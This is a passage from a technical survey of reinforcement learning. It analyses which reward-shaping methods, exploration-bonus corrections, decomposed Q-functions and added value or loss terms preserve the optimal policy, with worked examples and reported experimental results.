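Without this correction, the agent can do the opposite of what the designer advised. Suppose the designer recommends exiting at B by giving that action a potential of 0.5 and every other action a potential of 0. The learned value of exiting is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and that of returning to A is still 0.81, so an agent that compares only the learned values returns to A. Adding the potentials back restores the values of 1 and 0.81.

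With this correction, an agent whose learned values all start at zero first chooses the action with the highest potential, so it follows the advice from its first step. As the agent learns, Q̂ moves toward Q∗ − Φ, and the advice loses its influence on the final choice.

### A refuted method for arbitrary advice

Potentials over actions can still be an awkward way to express what an expert knows. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states. If both state-action pairs have a potential of 1 and the agent moves from one to the other, the shaping reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no encouragement.

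Their solution was to let the expert specify any reward R† and to learn a potential that reproduces it. The method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), trains Φ as a second value function on the negative of the expert's reward:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

Here β is a step size. The shaping reward is the discounted difference between successive versions of Φ, paired as Devlin and Kudenko require. Once Φ has converged, Φ(s, a) equals −R†(s, a) plus the discounted average of the next value of Φ, so the average shaping reward equals R†(s, a).

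Harutyunyan and colleagues also argued that the method preserves the optimal policy. The shaping rewards, summed from the first step, leave −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the initial potential. If Φ₀ is zero everywhere, there seems to be nothing to add back, so the agent can choose the action with the highest learned value.

The first test of DPBA used a 20 by 20 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners and an expert reward for moving right or down. An agent that received this reward directly found a loop and got worse over time, while the DPBA agent learned much faster than one without advice. In the second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the expert reward encouraged the agent to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. DPBA outperformed all four alternatives, including learning without advice. Each comparison used 50 runs of 100 episodes. The advice was always helpful,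 so the tests could not show whether the agent would recover from bad advice.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020; journal version 2022), Behboudian, Satsangi, Harutyunyan and colleagues found the error in the proof. The sum from the first step does leave −Φ₀, but the agent also chooses actions at later steps. The sum from step t leaves −Φₜ(s, a), and Φₜ is no longer zero because the agent has been training it, so the quantity to add back is the current potential.

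The two original claims also conflict. If the average shaping reward equals R†, the agent learns to maximise R + R†, and an arbitrary R† can change which policy is best.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the problem on a 2 by 2 grid where the expert rewarded moves away from the goal. Averaged over 50 runs, the DPBA agent did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration at the start did not help. Adding back Φₜ solved this, but with good advice the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative, so the value the agent now adds back is more negative than the values that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the actions the expert recommended.

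Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and combines them only when it chooses an action:

a = argmaxₐ [ Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a) ]

The minus sign is needed because Φ estimates the negative of the expert's reward. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice disappears after C episodes. The agent then learns without advice and can still converge to the optimal policy if it has enough training and exploration left.

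On the small grid, PIES reached the optimal policy despite the bad advice, and good advice sped up learning slightly. PIES also learned faster than the unadvised agent on the 20 by 20 grid and the pole task, but Behboudian and colleagues tested only good advice there. They tuned C separately for each case. On the small grid, the best value was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so a designer who does not know how good the advice is would have to guess C.

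### Exploration bonuses that the agent pays back

Intrinsic motivation gives an agent a bonus for novelty or surprise. This bonus usually depends on the agent's history and can change the optimal policy. For example, an agent rewarded for unpredictable observations may stay in front of a screen of random images instead of doing its task. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), first described in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), lets the agent collect its bonuses as usual and takes them all back at the end of the episode. If Fₜ is the bonus at step t and the last action is at step N − 1, the agent receives this in place of the last bonus:

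−(F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᴺ⁻²F_{N−2}) / γᴺ⁻¹

Dividing by γᴺ⁻¹ offsets the discounting of the last reward, so the total over the episode is zero. At any step, the future bonuses cancel against their later subtraction, leaving only the subtraction of past bonuses, which no current action can change.

The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions, and Forbes and colleagues call such bonuses future-agnostic. Most novelty bonuses meet this condition, but empowerment, which rewards states where the agent's future actions have a large influence, generally does not.

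The proof also requires the episode to end. In the three-state task with a bonus of 0.5 for moving from A to B, an agent with no time limit can loop forever and never lose any of the bonus.

Generalized reward matching (GRM), from the same research group, allows earlier repayment:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σᵢ γⁱ⁻ᵗ m(t, i) Fᵢ

The sum runs over all steps i up to t, and m(t, i) is the share of bonus i subtracted at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and none of it can be subtracted before the agent receives it. Forbes and colleagues tested versions that subtract each bonus after a delay of D steps or at the end of the episode, whichever is sooner. With D = 1 in the three-state task, the agent receives 0.5 for entering B and loses 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556 for leaving it in either direction. This is ordinary potential-based shaping with Φ(B) = 0.556. A delay longer than the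 episode gives PBIM.

These corrections were tested in DoorKey, a grid game in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n for the nth visit to a cell during an episode, with separate counts depending on whether the agent held the key. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, delaying the goal reward of 1 by a step reduces its discounted value by at most 0.005, while a second step in the same cell adds a bonus of 0.0125, so the agent has an incentive to delay.

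The learner was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. Some versions also subtracted the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final deduction of earlier bonuses would not make states near the goal look bad. The table gives the results for this α and γ.

| Bonus | Training steps to convergence | Average episode length at the end |
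|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Uncorrected | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| PBIM, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38.0 |

The uncorrected bonus helped the agent find the goal, but its final route took over 60 percent longer than the best agents' routes. All the methods labelled PBIM or GRM have the same guarantee, yet with one of them the agent never learned the task, and with another its final route took 51 steps.

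In a second test, a tabular Q-learner had to walk along the edge of a cliff. Without a bonus, it found the best route, which took 13 moves, in about 500 episodes. The test then added random network distillation (RND), a bonus that trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network and rewards the agent where the prediction is poor. With uncorrected RND, the agent took about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards and still ended with a suboptimal policy. GRM with D = 1 consistently reached the best route. Some other corrected agents ended with slightly longer routes, although the correction had not changed which route was optimal.

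### Corrections based on value estimates

PBIM and GRM both make the future total of the bonuses independent of the agent's current action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that preserving the optimal policy does not require this. Its counterexample is a bonus equal to the task reward, which doubles every reward and so leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even though the bonus total depends on what the agent does. GRM would remove that dependence and with it much of the useful information.

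Their own method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when it would alter the agent's preference between actions. It keeps separate value estimates for the task reward, Q_E and V_E, and for the bonuses, Q_I and V_I. Here V is the value of following the current policy from a state. For each action, ADOPS computes how far the action's total value falls short of the current policy's:

Ω = V_E(s) + V_I(s) − [ Q_E(s, a) + F + γV_I(s′) ]

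If the action is worse than the current policy on the task reward, ADOPS adds min(0, Ω − ε) to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number. This lowers the bonus, if necessary, just enough to keep the action worse overall. Otherwise it adds max(0, Ω), which raises the bonus if necessary to make the action at least as good overall.

For an agent in B whose current policy is to exit, exiting is worth 1. With the bonus of 0.5 for moving from A to B, returning to A is worth 0.81 in task reward plus 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in bonuses, or 1.26 in total. ADOPS subtracts 0.26 + ε from this total, so the agent still prefers to exit.

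If the agent is already looping, its policy earns no task reward and about 2.37 in bonuses. ADOPS adds 1.37 to the value of exiting, which makes exiting only as good as looping. The proof therefore also assumes that the learner converges only to "stable" policies. Looping is unstable because exiting is just as good for an agent that loops and strictly better for an agent that exits. The proof uses the true values, while the practical method uses estimates. However, ADOPS does not require episodes to end or bonuses to be future-agnostic.

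Forbes and colleagues compared the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, using PPO and RND. They also tested ADOPES, which starts with the uncorrected bonus and phases in the ADOPS correction as the value estimates improve. Their version of PIES faded out the bonus itself instead of a term in the action choice.

| Method | Runs | Game score compared with uncorrected RND |
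|---|---|---|
| PBIM | 1 for each of two versions | Never scored |
| GRM, D = 1 | 10 for each of two versions | Lower (p = 0.009 with the average subtracted, p = 0.031 without) |
| PIES | 20 | Lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher, with no significant difference reported |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |

PBIM failed because it divides by γᴺ⁻¹. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, the final penalty could reach the order of 10¹⁹, and the agent almost immediately learned to stand still. PIES did well at first, but its score dropped as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and the score never recovered. This suggests that the agent still needed the bonus.

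ADOPS and ADOPES both clearly beat PIES, with p-values below 0.0001. The evidence that ADOPES beats plain RND is weaker, since a p-value of 0.038 is modest given so many comparisons.

### Potentials over everything the agent has learned

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object to taking back exploration bonuses at the end of an episode. What an agent has learned about its environment is still useful in the next episode, so a potential that measures information should not return to zero.

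The analysis uses a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), which treats learning as a decision problem. Each BAMDP state contains the agent's physical state and its entire history, h, and a policy is a learning algorithm. The value of a BAMDP state is the value of the physical state under the agent's initial beliefs plus the value added by the information gathered since then. A novelty bonus signals information, while a bonus for being near the goal signals a good physical state. On this view, the noisy TV bonus fails because the random images are novel but carry no useful information.

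The corresponding shaping reward uses a potential φ over histories:

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

Lidayan and colleagues proved that this form is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the best learning algorithm under the shaped reward is also best under the task reward. The result applies to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an outer learner trains the learning algorithm.

In one test, an agent had 10 pulls on two slot machine arms that paid out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Rewarding the agent for pulling the first arm that had paid out taught it to stick with that arm too long, even when the other arm was better. Using the number of pulls of that first arm as a potential instead sped up learning and still led to the optimal strategy.

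For ordinary reinforcement learning, a weaker guarantee holds for potentials that are bounded and never decrease during training. Within an episode, the shaping rewards cancel except for the potential at the end, which the agent can still influence. But because the potential is bounded and never falls, it can eventually rise by less than any chosen ε. From then on, the agent can gain less than ε by raising it, so a policy that is optimal for the shaped reward is within ε of optimal for the task. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

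They tested such a potential with a DQN that had to find the one lever out of 100 that gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers tried so far, and γ was 0.9. Once the agent has tried them all, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 whichever lever it pulls. Across 32 runs, the agent tried more levers on average than a DQN without the bonus and still converged to pulling the right one, but a bonus for varied recent choices made the agent keep switching between the right lever and others.

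The choice of potential also mattered in Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. The car loses 1 point per step, so it should leave quickly. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO agents with three terms based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley. With the distance added directly to the reward, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the distance as an ordinary potential preserved the optimal policy but did not speed up learning, possibly because the agent lost shaping reward each time the car rolled back. Using the greatest distance reached so far in training, with some smoothing, avoided this penalty, and the agent learned to reach the goal sooner.

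## Analysis of terms added to the value estimates or to the loss

The proofs so far rely mostly on shaping rewards that cancel along a path. Many added terms do not cancel this way. A designer may put a term inside the bootstrapped target, sum several separately trained Q-functions, or change the loss. A rougher argument based only on the size of the term covers some of these cases.

### How far a small term can move the optimal values

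As noted earlier, an extra reward that never exceeds ε in absolute value moves the optimal Q-values by at most ε/(1 − γ). The same bound holds for any term b of that size that changes the result of each update. Write T for the Bellman operation, and let D be the largest difference between Q∗ = TQ∗ and the new fixed point, Q′ = TQ′ + b. Because T is a contraction, for every state and action

|Q′ − Q∗| = |TQ′ + b − TQ∗| ≤ ε + γD

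This includes the pair where the difference is D. Therefore D ≤ ε + γD, which gives

D ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

In the worst case, the term lowers the best action's value by ε/(1 − γ) and raises another action's value by the same amount. The greedy policy for Q′ is therefore also optimal for the task reward if every action gap exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ).

No smaller bound holds for every task. Suppose an agent must choose between two endless loops, and the term subtracts ε at every step of the better loop and adds ε at every step of the other. The difference between their values then changes by exactly 2ε/(1 − γ).

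The bound depends on where the term enters. A term B added to the value of the next state inside the target is multiplied by γ, so it moves the values by at most γε/(1 − γ). If B affects only the choice of action, the Q-values can still converge to Q∗, and a gap above 2ε between the best and second-best actions is enough to keep the optimal policy. With γ = 0.99, this is one hundredth of the gap required for a term in the reward.

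Adding a term B(s′) that depends only on the next state to the target has the same effect as adding a reward of γB(s′). This is a potential-based term without the −Φ(s) part. In the three-state task, the agent moves from A to B and can then exit for a reward of 1 or return to A. Setting B(s′) = 0.5 at state B acts like a bonus of 0.45 for each arrival, which is enough to make the agent loop forever.

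The gap condition is sufficient but not necessary. The action gap in that task is 0.19 and γ is 0.9, so the condition holds only for terms below 0.0095. But the bonus for moving from A to B can be over twenty times as large without changing the best action, and a potential-based term can have any size. The bound is loose here because it is computed for the worst possible term at every future step, while the bonus arrives only on every second step of the loop.

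The factor 1/(1 − γ) can also disappear when the size of the term depends on γ. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) analyses an approximate update for risk-sensitive agents. The update's error per step contains a factor of 1 − γ, which cancels the 1/(1 − γ), so the bias does not build up over the horizon.

For a trained DQN, the condition is usually too strict to be useful. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley et al., 2026) cites measurements of an agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest with Double DQN, a variant that reduces overestimation. The agent's average Q-value was 15, but its average action gap was only 0.04. With γ = 0.99 and a gap of 0.04, the condition guarantees that the best action stays the same only if the added terms are below 0.0002 per step. The measured gaps come from the network's estimates and may differ from the true gaps.

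If the condition fails, the term still changes the return of any fixed policy by at most ε/(1 − γ). The policy that is best with the term therefore earns at most 2ε/(1 − γ) less task reward than the best policy for the task alone. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2.

Small errors in the values can also add up through repeated bad choices. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves that an agent that looks one step ahead using state values off by less than ε loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ). A permanent term that affects only the choice of action can cause the same kind of loss, because the agent may repeat a small mistake at every step.

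### Adding separately learned Q-functions

A designer with several objectives could assign each one to a subagent with its own reward function and learning process. A central arbitrator would then add up the subagents' Q-values for each action and choose the action with the highest total. Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied this design in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* and found that the result is globally optimal if the subagents learn with SARSA, but generally not if they use Q-learning.

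The problem with Q-learning is that each component's target contains its own maximum. Component j learns the value of an action on the assumption that all later actions will serve objective j alone. Adding the components gives a sum of maxima, while the Bellman equation for the total reward contains the maximum of a sum:

Σⱼ maxₐ Qⱼ(s′, a) ≥ maxₐ Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a)

The two sides are equal if one action is best for every component. Otherwise the left side is larger, because it counts the benefits of several actions when the agent can take only one. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can stop an agent from ever reaching its goals.

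Suppose an agent stands at a central point with three goals, each worth 1 and one step away in a different direction. The agent can also wait, and it must pass through the centre to get from one goal to another. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Each goal has its own Q-function, trained separately.

If the agent waits, each goal is still one step away and each component gives waiting a value of 0.9, for a total of 2.7. If it moves to one goal, it collects 1 immediately, but the other two goals are now two steps away. Their components each give the move a value of 0.9² = 0.81, so the total is 2.62.

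| Action | Sum of the separate Q-values | True value if the agent then acts optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 0.9 × 2.47 ≈ 2.22 |
| Move to a goal | 1 + 2 × 0.81 = 2.62 | 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 ≈ 2.47 |

The agent waits, and because the next state is identical, it keeps waiting and earns nothing. Visiting the three goals in turn would earn rewards at steps 0, 2 and 4, worth about 2.47 in total. The sum overestimates the value of both actions, but it overestimates waiting by more, because each of the three components is computed as if the agent will go to that component's goal next.

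Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. It satisfies

maxₐ Σⱼ Qⱼ(s, a) < γ Σⱼ maxₐ Qⱼ(s, a)

The left side is the best total available from acting now, and the right side is the total for staying in place. The paper proves that the agent prefers to stay in a state, if it can, exactly when this inequality holds. In the three-goal example, the inequality holds for every γ between 0.5 and 1.

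Attractors can exist even without a "wait" action. In their version of the three-goal example, the agent walks into a wall forever. In other cases, it can keep moving among a set of states without ever completing a goal.

In the example above, a random step could stop the agent from waiting forever. Once it has collected one goal and returned to the centre, moving scores 1.81 and waiting scores 1.8, so it collects the rest. But randomness does not remove the preference for waiting. Laroche and colleagues also describe a task with two goals that ends as soon as the agent reaches either one. If each goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, waiting scores 1.8 and reaching a goal scores 1, even though the agent can never collect both.

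One of their two conditions for ruling out attractors is that no action is worse for any component than losing a turn. This can hold in scheduling, where work on one job only delays the others, but it fails in navigation, where walking towards one goal can take the agent further from another.

The other condition is γ ≤ 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. It rules out attractors when moves have predictable results, the agent can undo every move, and no reward is negative. With four actions, γ can be at most 1/3, so a reward ten steps away counts for less than 0.002 percent of its undiscounted value. Even without attractors, the agent's policy may not be optimal.

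Laroche and colleagues tested separate Q-learning in Pac-Boy, a maze game with fruits worth 1 point each and two ghosts that cost 10 points on contact. With γ = 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it played almost optimally, but when they added random noise to the rewards, it could no longer reliably detect distant fruits.

The same fault appears in neural network agents. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues tested the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), which sums Q-functions that each learn from one type of reward. In a grid task called CliffWorld, the agent stopped directly below a treasure worth 15 and pushed against a wall until the episode ended.

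The separate Q-values show why. Taking the treasure would end the episode, so the gold component included no future gold for that action. For the other actions, the gold component included gold that the agent could still collect, and the treasure component included the value of taking the treasure later. The sum therefore included two rewards that the agent's own policy never collected. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that such a policy can be arbitrarily poor even after unlimited training.

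A designer might train one Q-function for the task and add another as an auxiliary value term for avoiding damage. Even if each is correct for its own objective, the action with the highest summed value may suit neither. Bussmann and colleagues' Empathic DQN, discussed in a later section, likewise averages two separate maxima in its target.

### Evaluating every component under the same policy

The remedy is to choose the next action from the total and use that one action in every component's target:

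a⁺ = argmaxₐ Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a)

yⱼ = rⱼ + γQⱼ(s′, a⁺)

Adding up these targets gives r + γ maxₐ Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a), which is the ordinary Q-learning target for the total reward. Laroche and colleagues use this to prove that the sum of the component Q-functions converges to the optimal Q-function if every component observes the full state.

In the three-goal example, each component's estimate now reflects when the agent will actually reach that component's goal. Moving to the first goal has a value of 1 in the first component, 0.81 in the second and 0.656 in the third, for a total of 2.47. Waiting delays all three rewards by a step and has a total value of 2.22, so the agent moves.

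Juozapaitis and colleagues also proved that each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. The total follows ordinary Q-learning, so after finitely many updates it is accurate enough that each component's update becomes a contraction towards the correct values. The usual contraction argument does not apply earlier in training, because each component's target depends on the action with the highest total value, and that action keeps changing. The proof covers the tabular case. Their neural network version, which applies the same targets to a DQN, learned the optimal policy in CliffWorld.

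Using SARSA, as Russell and Zimdars proposed, also evaluates all components under one policy, but that policy includes the agent's random exploration. If the designer turns off exploration after training, the Q-values no longer match the policy the agent follows.

Another option is to evaluate every component under a completely random policy. Later actions then follow the same policy for all components, so no attractor can arise. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives every pellet, fruit and ghost in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man its own reward function, and Laroche and colleagues report that random-policy values worked well there. However, a random walk near danger often ends badly, so the agent avoids places it could cross safely. In Pac-Boy, such an agent rarely collected the last fruits.

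The proof for the shared target requires components that observe the full state, but much of the appeal of decomposition is that each component needs only the details relevant to it. A component that observes only one fruit has to estimate which action has the highest total value, because it lacks the information to determine this. Laroche and colleagues have no convergence guarantee for this case, although training converged in all their experiments. In Pac-Boy, this agent played almost optimally with γ = 0.9. It also outperformed separate Q-learning when the noise in its rewards had a hundred times the variance.

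Separate components can also show whether a shaping reward affects the agent's choices. With potential-based shaping and a final potential of zero, the shaping component's correct value is −Φ(s) for every action, so it cannot change which action has the highest total value. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, with separate components for landing, crashing, fuel and several shaping rewards. The shaping components dominated almost all the agent's decisions, even near the landing pad. Either the shaping was not exactly potential-based or the network had not learned the components accurately.

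### Changing the values without changing the best action

A term in the value update can preserve the optimal policy even if it is large and not potential-based. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) proved this in *Increasing the Action Gap* for a family of updates that lower the values of inferior actions.

They motivate the idea with an agent that can repeatedly eat cake. Eating gives a reward of 1 but has a 50 percent chance of moving the agent to a permanently bad state. Abstaining gives no reward but is slightly better. The optimal Q-value of eating, which is the value of eating once and abstaining from then on, is −δ for a small positive δ. An agent that overestimates this value by a little more than δ will eat every time. With γ = 0.9, that policy has a value of about −1.82δ.

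The consistent Bellman operator computes values as if the agent repeats an action whenever it leads back to the same state. Under this operator, the value of eating becomes −1.82δ, so the value estimates can be further off before the agent makes the wrong choice.

A more general method is advantage learning, which Leemon Baird introduced in the 1990s. In the form used by Bellemare and colleagues, it subtracts a fraction κ of each action's current shortfall:

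T_AL Q(s, a) = TQ(s, a) − κ [ maxₐ′ Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here κ is at least 0 and below 1. The subtraction is zero for whichever action currently has the highest value.

A short calculation shows why a fixed point of this update has the right best action. Let V be the highest Q-value in a state. For any action, rearranging the equation Q = T_AL Q gives

V − Q(s, a) = [ V − TQ(s, a) ] / (1 − κ)

The left side cannot be negative, so TQ(s, a) never exceeds V, and it equals V for the greedy action. Therefore V is the maximum of TQ(s, a) over the actions. This is the Bellman optimality equation for state values, so V must equal V∗. Each suboptimal action's value falls short of V∗ by 1/(1 − κ) times the original gap.

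In the three-state task with κ = 0.5, exiting at B keeps its value of 1, and the value of returning to A falls from 0.81 to 0.62. The gap between the two actions doubles from 0.19 to 0.38. With κ = 0.9, the value of returning falls to −0.9 and the gap is 1.9. Neither 0.62 nor −0.9 is the expected return from going back to A, but exiting is still the best action.

Bellemare and colleagues proved more generally that an update preserves an optimal policy and does not shrink the action gaps if its result always lies between TQ and T_AL Q for some κ below 1. The update need not be a contraction, and the values of suboptimal actions need not converge. The penalty may temporarily fall on the best action during training, but that action's value must eventually reach V∗. They also show that updates above TQ, or below T_AL Q with κ = 1, can fail even in a task with a single state.

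This is consistent with the theorem that only potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy in every task, because the theorem covers extra rewards fixed in advance. The penalty in advantage learning changes with the agent's own estimates and is zero for the action the agent currently prefers.

Bellemare and colleagues tested alternatives to DQN's update rule on 60 Atari games, with ten runs per game. Advantage learning scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 games and lower on one. A version that also favoured repeating the same action was better on 35 and worse on one. The proof assumes exact values, so the evidence for neural networks comes from the experiments.

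A related method, Munchausen reinforcement learning, adds a multiple of τ log π(a | s) to the reward, where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's softmax policy chooses action a, and τ controls how random that policy is. The term is close to zero for an action the agent almost always chooses and strongly negative for an unlikely one. Iwaki (2025) explains in *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning* that this term equals a softened version of the shortfall in advantage learning.

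The log-policy term has no lower limit. Iwaki applied it to six simulated control tasks with continuous actions, where it quickly became much larger than the rewards and the agent learned poorly. Using a function to keep it between −1 and 1 greatly improved performance. Munchausen versions of DQN clip the term, typically at −1, and Iwaki derives conditions under which updates with a bounded term still converge. These methods also reward variety in the agent's choices, so they generally converge to a solution of the problem with that added reward rather than the original one.

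Changing the network's design can increase the action gaps without changing the target. Nagarajan and colleagues added a final layer that scales up the average of the Q-values in each state, so the rest of the network can represent the differences between actions more easily. The layer can still output any set of Q-values, so the fixed point of exact Q-learning is the same. Across 57 Atari games, the layer improved DQN's overall performance, reduced overestimation in every game, and increased the action gap relative to the average Q-value in most games.

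### Terms in the loss

A term added to the loss can move the Q-values away from the Bellman target even if it doesn't change the target itself. The table shows the effects with exact Q-values, or with a network flexible enough to fit them.

| Term added to the loss | Fixed point of the Q-values | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary prediction head | Same | Same |
| Penalty on the size of Q-values | Moves | Can change |
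| Margin loss for demonstrations | Moves unless the expert's action already leads by the margin | Can change |
| Conservative penalty | Moves unless the learned policy matches the data | Can change |

An auxiliary prediction head is an extra output that shares most of the network with the Q-values but predicts something else. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists examples such as the next reward, whether the episode is about to end, and values over several time horizons. Training the head is meant to make the shared layers learn useful features. The agent does not use these predictions to choose actions or compute targets, so they can affect the Q-values only through the shared weights.

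If the network can fit both the predictions and the Q-values, the extra loss does not move the fixed point. With limited capacity or training, the two compete. One common auxiliary task is to predict the network's own internal features at the next step:

L_aux = | f(φₜ) − φₜ₊₁ |²

Here φₜ is the vector of features at step t and f is a small prediction network. Making every feature constant would reduce this loss to zero but leave the network unable to tell states apart, so the Q-learning loss has to prevent it. If some features change unpredictably, the auxiliary loss favours shrinking or dropping them, even when they matter for the return.

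Evidence is mixed on whether such heads help. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) cites theoretical work in which predicting features greatly helps an agent learn values, but that work assumes linear features and models. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) tested feature prediction with neural networks, in a method that learns a policy and its values together. The extra loss was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. It may help most when the reward carries little information.

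A penalty on the Q-values themselves has a more predictable effect. Suppose the loss for each table entry is (y − Q)² + λQ². For a given target, the minimum is at Q = y/(1 + λ), so the fixed point satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ] / (1 + λ)

This is the Bellman equation for a task in which both the rewards and the discount factor are divided by 1 + λ. Scaling the rewards does not affect the best action, but lowering the discount factor can. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.01, the effective discount factor is about 0.98. An agent that should wait 50 steps for a reward of 1 will instead take an immediate reward of 0.5.

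Nagarajan and colleagues tested regularised dueling Q-learning, which uses a more elaborate penalty. It splits each Q-value into a part shared by all actions and a part specific to one action, and penalises the squares of both. With a coefficient of 0.001, it outperformed both DQN and their added layer across the 57 games. A biased fixed point can therefore be worth accepting if it makes learning more stable.

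The margin loss in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, described earlier, has this form for a state where the expert chose a_E:

G = maxₐ [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

Here m(a) is zero for the expert's action and a positive margin for every other action. Demonstrations usually cover only a few actions per state. *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) explains that the loss keeps the values of the untried actions reasonable.

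Suppose an expert in the three-state task correctly exits at B, the margin is 0.5, and the margin loss is added with weight 0.2 to the squared errors of the two actions. The true gap between the action values is 0.19, which is less than the margin. At the fixed point, exiting has a value of 1.1 instead of 1 and returning to A has a value of about 0.79, so exiting is still the best action at B.

Bootstrapping then spreads the inflated value backwards. The value of moving from A to B rises from 0.9 to 0.99. If the agent could also end the task at A for a reward of 0.95, it should do so, but it would now move to B. Correct advice in one state can therefore lead to a wrong choice in an earlier one.

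If the expert wrongly returns to A from B, the agent still exits as long as the weight is below about 0.32. With a weight of 0.4, the value of exiting falls to 0.8 and the value of returning rises to about 1.05, so the agent loops forever and receives no reward. According to *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, the original method keeps the demonstrations in the replay buffer permanently and applies the margin loss to them throughout training. The bias therefore persists, unlike that of advice whose weight falls to zero.

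Conservative penalties move the fixed point on purpose. They are designed for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of past data and cannot test its estimates. If it overestimates an action that rarely appears in the data, nothing corrects the mistake. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a term that lowers Q-values in general and raises them for the actions in the data. A common form is

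G = E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_D) ]

where a_D is the action recorded in the data. The first part is a smooth approximation of the highest Q-value.

For example, suppose a task ends after one choice between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.8, and the better action makes up 10 percent of the data. If the loss is half the average squared error plus 0.1 times G, minimizing it gives the better action a value of about 0.65 and the worse one about 0.84. The agent then prefers the worse action, although both rewards in the data are exact.

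The worse action's Q-value of 0.84 is also above its true value of 0.8. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the theory does not guarantee a lower bound for every action. The guarantee applies to the average over the learned policy's choices. In the example, a softmax policy based on these Q-values has an estimated value of 0.75, which is below its true value of 0.89.

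*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the size of this underestimate. Without approximation error, it is proportional to

Σₐ [ π(a | s) − π_D(a | s) ]² / π_D(a | s)

where π is the learned policy and π_D is the policy that produced the data. The shift is zero only if the two policies match, and it is largest when the agent prefers actions that are rare in the data. In two simulated walking and running tasks with a mixture of expert and random data, conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random data grew.

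More data can reduce the harm if the designer also increases λ, the weight on the Bellman error relative to the other part of the loss. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) bounds the learned policy's shortfall for a version that also keeps the policy close to a reference policy. With n samples, one part of the bound grows with λ/n and the other with C/λ, where C is larger when the data cover the optimal policy's choices poorly. If λ grows in proportion to √n, both parts shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the chosen function class can represent Q∗ and the results of Bellman updates.

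Another approach replaces one bias with another. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an update whose fixed point combines the learned policy with the policy that produced the data, and generally differs from Q∗. Giving more weight to the data policy speeds up convergence and limits overestimation. With a suitable weight, the method avoids some of the excessive pessimism of other conservative methods.

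## Analysis of which guarantees survive inside a Deep Q-Network

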